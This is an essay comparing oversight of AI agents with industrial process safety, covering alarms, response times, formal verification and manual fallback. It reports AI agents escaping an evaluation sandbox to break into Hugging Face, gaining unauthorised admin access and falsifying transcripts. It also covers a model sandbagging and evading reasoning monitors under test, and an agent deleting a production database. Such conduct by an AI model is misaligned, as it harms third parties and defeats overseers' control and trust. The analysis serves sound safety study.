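Heat works in much the same way. If 40 cubic metres of water receives one megawatt more heat than it loses, it warms by a little over a third of a degree Celsius a minute. A dynamic simulator links many balances like these with formulas for how valves, pumps and pressures determine the flows. It calculates every flow, advances the simulated plant by a second or so, and repeats. An instructor can jam a valve in the simulator and let a trainee see the effects of reacting too late, which nobody would allow on a real tower. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller was trained in the simulator. Although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody thought to include, it can calculate the effects of a combination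 of valve settings that nobody has tried.

How far to trust a simulator's predictions depends on the numbers inside it. Mass balances hold everywhere, but engineers have to use measurements to estimate other things, such as how much liquid a half-open valve lets through or how readily heat crosses a metal surface. These estimates are reliable near the conditions in which the measurements were taken, and they go out of date. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how dirt, mineral scale and corrosion reduce a refrigeration machine's performance over months or years, until cleaning makes its efficiency jump back up.

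### Google's cooling plants

A controller that searches for savings may well leave the familiar range, because engineers have often already found the savings inside it. Google's data centres are the best-known example. Their servers turn electricity into heat, and a cooling plant removes it with pumps, fans and chillers (large refrigeration machines).

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the plant operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found it too much work to carry out the recommendations by hand, so the companies let the system control the equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chooses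 the combination that should use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints.

The AI system discards actions it has low confidence in and checks the rest against constraints the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the instructions against its own list of constraints. Google also limited the AI system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary on-site rules.

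The system still surprised them. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was struck that it had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, the engineer Peter Pellerzi describes watching the system turn down a chiller and thinking, "what is it doing?" It then ran the fans and pumps a little faster and got the same cooling for less power, because it was anticipating the weather two hours ahead. Pellerzi builds data centres and says he isn't an expert on this system, so his story is better evidence of how its choices look to an engineer than of how it makes them.

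An operator who took over at that moment could still use a heat balance to estimate how fast the water would warm. But they wouldn't know from experience whether the low chiller setting was a mistake, and the plant would be set up for a forecast they might not have seen. The narrow operating range should help by keeping the plant close to conditions that the ordinary rules can handle. It also limits the savings, and Google said it planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Google reported that the savings had already grown from 12% to around 30% in nine months. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such reported savings are not always comparable and that other operators may not learn much about their own sites from them.

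Luo and colleagues tested a similar algorithm in two commercial properties, alternating daily between the learned controller and the usual rules for three months at each site. Control therefore changed hands routinely, which never happened during the 35-day run at Yokkaichi. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as well as the rules did. Control went back to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could find no permitted action. Somebody then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. This is good evidence for a fallback, although the fallback was a set of rules and not a person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the trials were two field experiments and not a broad, lasting rollout.

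Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants. They started with less than a year of records from the old rules, which had repeated many of the same settings. A model could predict these records well while ignoring the settings, and the early models did. The engineers couldn't see this problem in the usual measure of prediction error. They found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts and past data led them to expect. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot, so a model that predicts no difference hasn't learned the effect of adding a chiller.

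One of the controller's discoveries would have looked like a fault on the control-room screen. The water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, but the controller set a chiller to 47°F. This was correct because the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used to enforce the limit. An operator who knew about the mismatch could have worked out that the setting was correct, but one who didn't might reasonably have taken over.

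### What tests before release can predict

Some of the predictability of a plant carries over to AI agents. Deleting a folder removes it whether a person or an agent gives the command. An overseer who stops an agent and finishes the job alone can rely on software behaving as documented, much as a plant operator relies on a valve. But the overseer can predict less than the operator can, because the people and outside services that the agent has already contacted may respond in ways that no manual describes.

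It also doesn't help an overseer who is deciding whether to step in, or who wants to correct the agent and let it continue. That person has to predict what the agent will do, whereas the tank operator could work out the 20 minutes from the flows alone.

Predictions of how a model will respond are usually based on its behaviour in tests before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI took the tasks from its own use of its coding agent Codex, so they should resemble real work more closely than invented scenarios do.

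A result like this can help a company choose between two models. It is much less useful to someone whose agent has just done something odd, because a rate over 54,000 tasks doesn't determine what that agent will do next. The rate may also differ at other companies, where agents do different work with different tools and could damage different things. Luo and colleagues had the same difficulty with the cooling records, which were a poor guide to settings that the old rules had never used. They could rely on cooling experts who knew roughly what the right answer should be, but there may be no such expert for an agent in a new situation.

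A language model may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas the liquid in a tank rises at the same rate whether or not an engineer is measuring it. The model receives its test as text, which may contain signs that it is a test, and the model may respond to those signs. If it does, the results describe its behaviour under test and not in use. AISI could not rule this out in its simulated tests of Astra.

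Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look safer than it is. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when AISI made clear that its target was a real person. The evidence on deliberate underperformance is less reassuring. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, they found that it could deliberately score below its ability on an evaluation without being caught. This does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks them.

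### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the closest thing an overseer has to a live gauge, because it can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. A person or program reading along in AISI's tests could have stopped Astra when it noted that an action was out of scope.

OpenAI automatically monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, but said at the model's release in September 2026 that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes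 the model card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In the company's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign of the model hiding a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write out its steps to solve harder ones. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

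The trend may continue for reasons unrelated to evasion. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts. This design passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

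The solvent tank's switch was an independent check because it had its own sensor. Written reasoning comes from the same model that chooses the action, so whatever corrupts the choice may also corrupt the reasoning. An overseer should take suspicious reasoning seriously, but reasoning that looks clean is only weak reassurance.

Instead of relying on the model's own account, researchers could inspect the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of these numbers, whereas a distillation tower provides readings only where someone has installed a sensor. But the model's numbers are hard to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that engineers usually show that a system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, and that this is seldom possible for learned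 behaviour. Both have long worked on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight control, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI research.

They also explain why plant engineers can often do without detailed inspection. A nuclear plant's protection system enforces limits on pressure, temperature and flow without detailed sensing of the reactor core. If researchers found a similarly short list of informative readings inside an agent's network, an overseer could use it without understanding the rest of the network. But the researchers would first have to show that the list stayed reliable in untested situations.

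### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to write down for AI the kind of model that physics provides for a process plant. It describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world responds to actions. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that world model.

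The 5-metre tank is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the feed, and every 5 minutes a separate device measures the level and shuts off the feed if the level is above 4.5 metres. The world model is the formula for the level, plus the assumption that inflow never exceeds outflow by more than 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The specification is that the level must stay below 4.8 metres. The level can rise by at most 5 cm a minute, or 25 cm between checks. So if it is 4.5 metres or less at one check, it can be no more than 4.75 metres at the next, when the device shuts off the feed if the level has passed 4.5. This proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses the feed, so the tank meets the specification whatever the controller does.

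Most systems need a much harder proof, but finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, describes using AI to search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence guarantees that the system has the required property. A small, trusted program then checks the certificate, which takes far less work than finding it, so nobody has to trust the AI that did the search.

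People do have to trust the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out a second pipe that feeds the tank, the proof is still valid but the tank can overflow. The specification can be wrong just as easily. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which presents a simulated cooling plant, includes a deliberately easy exercise in which an AI chooses how many chillers to run, with no constraints and no regard for temperature. The optimal answer is to run none, and a verifier could confirm that this uses the least energy, but a real building would overheat.

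Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection is that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps by which engineers make critical systems safe. It includes describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It omits, or at best leaves implicit, searching for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall argument that the system is safe enough to use. They consider these the hardest steps and the ones most likely to fail. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

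This is a strong objection to treating a proof as sufficient, but a weaker reason not to seek one, since verification works well for aircraft. It works there partly because people wrote the software and can follow it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that verification is difficult for AI systems, which their makers don't understand in the same way. They add that a general-purpose model's environment is typically unknown, so whoever builds an application with it has to do the earlier steps. That could be manageable for an agent that only drafts invoice payments, but hardly for one with a terminal and open internet access.

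Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has moved away from its original aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, is backing it with £59 million. In early 2024 the programme set out to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper." It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled this part because he now expected general progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities anyway.

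His successor, Nora Ammann, also gives a political reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18 million has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as their first application, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a call, open since September 2026, for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software. An earlier American military programme showed that verified software could survive sustained attack, including on a crewed helicopter, but the work of proving software correct has historically grown too quickly with the software's size. Ammann's programme aims to use AI to keep that work manageable.

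Some of the planned tools would help people oversee software the way the mass balance helps the operator. One would monitor a running system and raise an alarm when observations no longer fit the mathematical model, as when a gauge shows a falling level in a tank that must be filling. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. If its assumptions held, an overseer could rely on it to block forbidden connections without predicting the agent's behavior, but would still have to judge what the agent was likely to do with the permitted ones.

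## How much time does a person have?

A correct prediction doesn't help an overseer who has no time left to act on it. Plant engineers call the time available, from the failure to the harmful event, the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a short formula:

process safety time = (harmful value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

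The harmful value is the level, temperature or pressure at which something overflows, bursts or burns. Engineers often don't know it exactly, so Akintoye and Harrow use the equipment's design limit instead. They then check the estimate in a dynamic simulator, because few processes change at a steady rate.

Their formula measures time from the alarm, whereas the international standard they quote measures it from the failure. The alarm is the more useful starting point for the operator, who probably doesn't know anything is wrong until it sounds.

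### The operator's share

The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. The process then needs time to respond. A large valve takes a while to close, and a vessel can go on heating after someone turns off the burner because the metal around it is still hot.

The 5-metre tank was 20 minutes from overflowing, with its level at 4 metres and rising by 5 cm a minute. Suppose the alarm sounds at 4.2 metres and the operator has to send a colleague to close a valve by hand. The times for each step are illustrative.

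| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since the failure | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reaches the alarm | 4 | 4 | 4.20 m |
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 | 5 | 4.25 m |
| Operator diagnoses the fault | 6 | 11 | 4.55 m |
| Operator decides what to do | 2 | 13 | 4.65 m |
| Colleague reaches and turns the valve | 3 | 16 | 4.80 m |
| Flow into the tank stops | 2 | 18 | 4.90 m |

The operator saves the tank with 10 cm and two minutes to spare. If the diagnosis had taken nine minutes instead of six, the tank would have overflowed.

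A safety engineer would not rely on this alarm. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) sets minimum times for treating a person's response as a layer of protection in its own right. The operator must have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, or more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The time allowed should also be no more than half the process safety time. Here the alarm leaves 16 minutes, so the response should take no more than 8. That is too short for a job out in the plant and shorter than the 12 minutes these people needed. If the level rose by only 2 cm a minute, the alarm would leave 40 minutes, and the same response would fit easily within half of that.

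Other guidance gives the operator more time. Akintoye and Harrow cite a British industry guideline that recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for answering a safety alarm. This is closer to Bridges' figures than it looks, because his rule about halves already requires a process safety time of more than 20 minutes for a job in the plant. Nuclear practice is stricter. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its Safety Assessment Principles, expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes.

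Half an hour is also the most time Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves when they came in early to get a feel for the process, and five minutes is far less. Bridges makes up the difference with practice, because operators often won't have time to look up a procedure when such an alarm sounds. The response has to be second nature, which may take one drill per operator per alarm per year. Drills work for alarms that somebody foresaw, but they don't show the operator what is happening in a plant that has got into an unfamiliar state. An agent's overseer also has no comparable list of alarms to rehearse.

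### How much credit a person gets

Even with enough time, people sometimes fail to act or do the wrong thing. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that in a well-designed system this typically happens once in every ten times a person needs to respond. A plant may be able to claim one failure in a hundred if it takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them.

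Suppose a tank's feed valve sticks open once a year. If the only safeguard is an operator who fails to respond one time in ten, which is the typical figure, the tank will overflow about once in ten years. Adding an independent switch that fails once in a hundred demands would reduce that to about once in a thousand years. Most of the reduction comes from the switch, which is why a plant with a serious hazard rarely relies on the operator alone. If a company claims that an alarm and its operator reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats them as a full safety system, which must meet a stricter standard.

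Bridges also gives operators no credit for correcting a problem that their own mistake started, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or a wrong idea about the plant, is probably still there. This restriction applies directly to AI because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent's overseer is usually its user. A plant engineer would give users no credit for catching the result of their own careless instruction to an agent.

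### Plant failures that are too fast for anyone

Many plant failures leave no time for a person to respond, which people tend to forget when they contrast slow plants with fast software. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three such failures on a column that recovers xylene, a raw material for plastics: a valve closed and the column's pressure climbed, a compressor overheated, and the liquid at the bottom of the column drained away. All three reached their limits well before the recommended 20 to 30 minutes, so the engineers concluded that an alarm could not count as protection against any of them.

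A power grid, which ties many power stations together, can fail faster still. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. In its factual report of October 2025, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57 and the complete collapse at 12:33:24, 27 seconds later. High voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Automatic systems cut off some customers to reduce demand and disconnected the lines to France, but the collapse continued.

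Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed that in 27 seconds. The operators did have a chance to help earlier, while the grid was still running. In the preceding half-hour, they had seen two periods of oscillation and taken steps that calmed them, but those steps also raised the voltage, which worsened a problem they had not yet recognised.

Bainbridge argued that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that if the stakes are too high to go without one, the plant should not be built. The Iberian case shows that even a fast response is unreliable if it doesn't suit the failure that actually happens. Automatically cutting off customers remedies too little generation, but this failure began with too much voltage.

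### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents lasted days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the evaluation. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

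| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
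| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably the intruders |

If the failure is the agents' return to the internet and the harmful event is the entry into Hugging Face, the process safety time was about 76 and a half hours. The agents had earlier broken into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, on 9 July, and counting from that break-in would reduce the time to 32 hours. Either figure would be ample for a plant, but OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the entry into Hugging Face, and nearly six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own about nine days after the entry.

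In the operator's terms, people at OpenAI had detected the fault several times before the alert on 19 July without diagnosing it. In late May, a team inside the company noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool picked up unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator rights over it. Staff took the service down, closed the routes they knew about and resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days later. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not realise what the communication between agents meant.

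OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

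Hugging Face was quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The last recovered action came after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody put them together while the attack was running. Two days was still too slow. OpenAI calculates that the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines, and they did it over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

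The number of actions was another difficulty. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of them from 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, rising to one every 11 seconds on 11 July, the busiest day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Even with three days available, a person could not have read all this as it happened. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

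That is a different problem from the 27 seconds in Iberia. An overseer didn't need to follow every action to see that agents were on the internet without permission. Promptly reporting one such fact to someone with authority to stop the run would have been enough. The overseer needed something like the tank's level gauge, but different people at OpenAI each had part of the information it would have shown.

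Speed did matter on 19 July. OpenAI stopped the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI and created an administrator account. The investigators were diagnosing a system while it was still running, as plant operators often have to. But nothing physical prevented them from stopping the evaluation when the alert came in and diagnosing it afterwards.

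### Nine seconds, and the permission prompt

An agent with the right access can also do damage before anyone notices. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups, which the hosting company, Railway, had kept in the same place as the data.

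By Bridges' standards, nine seconds leaves no role for an operator. AI companies usually handle such actions by making the agent ask permission first, which in principle gives the user unlimited time to think.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. At that rate, users would refuse 70 of every 1,000 prompts. If 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the 70 refusals could include all ten or none. HSE's figure of one failure in ten covers only the occasions when the operator needed to act. The equivalent for agents would be the share of dangerous requests that people approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

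Many users also stop answering approval prompts altogether. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible use of attention, but Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly, and it brings back the problem of the nine seconds.

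OpenAI offers an automatic check instead, in which another model reviews any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but it was not switched on at the time. The test also favoured the reviewer, because OpenAI ran it after the incident on behaviour it already knew about. Still, the approach follows Bainbridge's rule, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves."

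### Pausing, copying and replaying

Software does have an advantage over a reactor, because an overseer can pause it. A paused agent does nothing, so the overseer can take Bainbridge's half-hour or a whole week to find out what it was doing, whereas the liquid in the tank keeps rising while a plant operator thinks. The overseer can also slow an agent down, for example by allowing it one action a minute. With a copy of the agent's files and transcript, the overseer can investigate without touching the original, or rerun the agent from an earlier point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A plant operator needs a simulator to see what would have happened with a different valve setting.

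Being able to pause an AI agent is a large advantage. If the pause comes before the harm, the overseer needn't be short of time, even when the agent is fast. This weakens the inference that taking over from AI must be at least as hard as taking over a plant.

Someone still has to decide to pause. OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation on 27 June, but the people on call saw no reason to. An automatic pause, triggered by something as simple as an unexpected internet connection, would not have relied on their judgement. False alarms would waste some computing time and annoy people, but they would be much less disruptive than an unnecessary refinery shutdown. A pause is safe only if the half-finished work can be left as it is.

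Copying an AI model makes it harder to stop as well as easier, because every copy has to be found. A plant's distillation tower is a single unit in a known place. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible by 23 July, then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Replay also has limits. A language model can respond differently to the same transcript, so investigators may have to repeat a run many times to learn how likely a particular action was. Outside services may have changed since the original run, or may be unsafe to use again. Replay also requires an accurate record, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on,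 which suggests keeping a record that the agent can't reach.

More importantly, a pause or a rerun restores only the agent's files, its memory of the task and the machine it runs on, and doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere. Hugging Face could rebuild its compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials, but it couldn't recall the four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded, or make sure that nobody had read the private data they had copied to public pages. The damage could have been worse. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, as saying that the agent ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems only as a simulation.

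The changes an agent makes outside itself can also help later agents. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Resetting the earlier agents to a clean state would not have removed those keys.

For some actions, engineers can build in the time a person needs to step in. Railway restored PocketOS's data, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company had changed the command involved to delay deletions. The delay gives people more time to respond, as a taller tank does when the level is rising. A bank can likewise hold a payment, and a mail program can hold a message for a minute before sending it. But delays and backups don't help once a stranger has read the message or copied the data, so an overseer who wants to approve or block such actions has to do so before the agent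 acts.

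## Can anyone do the work without the AI?

When an overseer stops an agent in time, someone still has to finish the work. At Yokkaichi, the operators could have gone back to adjusting the two valves by hand, as they had until the project began. Two cyberattacks on industrial companies give some idea of how useful it is to be able to go back to manual work. Both attacks suddenly took away computers that people had come to depend on, much as happens when a company switches off an AI system it no longer trusts, although neither attack involved AI.

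### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost its computer network to a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that two hours passed before a worker at an operations centre in Hungary realised what was happening and took the whole network offline. By then the attack had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. The company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups.

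In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, two of the company's executives explain that the production machinery had no direct connection to the general IT platform. Most factories could therefore keep working, but not for long, because they had lost their customer lists and order books.

The damage varied with how much each business needed that information. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* lists energy, bauxite and alumina production as normal after a week, and primary metal and rolled products as normal but with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which pushes heated aluminium through shaped dies to make parts such as window frames, did much worse. Insurance Journal (2019) reported two days after the attack that it was running at half capacity. By 26 March, three of its units had reached 70–80% of their usual output, but a fourth, Building Systems,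 was almost at a standstill. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 1* gives 85% for the three units and around 60% for Building Systems. Technical staff serving Building Systems customers in Britain were drawing plans with pencils and rulers, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*.

The plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, was hit hardest. Hydro owns more than 50,000 dies, and software told the workers which one to take off the shelf for each order. Without the software, they didn't know what to make. Staff phoned customers to ask for their orders again and printed them using old PCs from a storeroom, and salespeople carried the sheets to the plant floor. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, by contrast, production hardly suffered. The sales manager distrusted the IT system, so every Monday he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder.

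Some plants lacked manual skills as well as paper. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, says certain machines had become so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand, and that retired workers came back to help. Accounts of what the retirees did differ. In *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, an article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, Briggs (2019) describes them as people who knew the old paper system. BloombergQuint found pensioners printing and sorting orders at a plant in Magnor, Norway. Molland thinks headlines about pensioners saving the company went too far. Still, Hydro was drawing on the knowledge of people it no longer employed, and could not have done so indefinitely. Molland adds that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and learned that some manual controls were worth putting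 back.

Most of Hydro worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, and its *Fourth quarter 2019* estimates 650–750 million for the full year. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority gives a higher figure, more than 800 million. The lost output is harder to establish. Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the first quarter of 2019, down 8% according to Argus' *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*. But only the last 13 days of that quarter came after the attack, and ProgramBusiness says Hydro had already planned for somewhat lower volumes.

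### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes operators watching the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands from the control rooms, so the operators couldn't close the breakers remotely.

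Engineers drove to the substations, worked the breakers by hand, and restored power within six hours. E&E News attributes this to Soviet-era manual controls that were still in place. It also quotes an American official, Suzanne Spaulding, who credited the people "who got in trucks and knew where to go."

The companies took far longer to restore remote control and were still running the substations manually more than two months later. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the outage minor for the power system as a whole, because it was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers, though it was probably critical for the companies.

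Manual operation restored power within hours in Ukraine, but parts of Hydro were still well below normal after two weeks. One reason is that the Ukrainian task was simpler. A breaker is either open or closed, and an engineer standing in front of it needs little other information, while workers at an extrusion plant need to know what each customer ordered.

Luck helped in both cases, since nobody seems to have kept the Soviet controls or Cressona's old PCs to prepare for a cyberattack. A Wired article reposted by Low (2016) cites experts who thought a similar attack could do more harm in the United States, where many grid control systems have no manual backup. Modernising a plant tends to remove the ability to run it by hand unless somebody pays to preserve that ability.

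### Work that people still do, and work they used to do

AI systems do some work that people still do every day. Suppose an office receives 400 invoices a day. An agent handles half of them and four clerks handle the rest. If the agent stops, the clerks know how to do its share, but their own share already fills their day. After five working days, the office will have a backlog of 1,000 invoices. An overseer therefore has to ask how much of the agent's work people could take on, as well as whether they know how to do it.

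Other work is like the machines at Hydro in that people used to do it and now do it less or not at all. Bainbridge expected skill to fade in these circumstances, and a study of colonoscopy may have measured an example. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the system's help.

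Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

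If fading skill caused all of this, the skill faded within months, and the doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients with adenomas they would previously have found. But the study was observational, and the two periods may have differed in other ways. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired, and they may also have seen different patients.

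Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Either their own skill had declined by more than the AI added, or something else was reducing detection in both groups. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but weaker evidence of how quickly that performance falls. Even if lost skill explains the whole decline, a hospital whose AI failed would still have doctors who could do the examination, though less well than before.

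Work can pass from the first group to the second quickly. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how closely engineers directed or corrected the code. Most of those engineers presumably still remember how to write it themselves, since they were doing so a little over a year earlier, but it's unclear whether they could produce as much without Claude. A recruit who arrived in 2026 may never have worked there without it.

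### Work that people never did at that speed or difficulty

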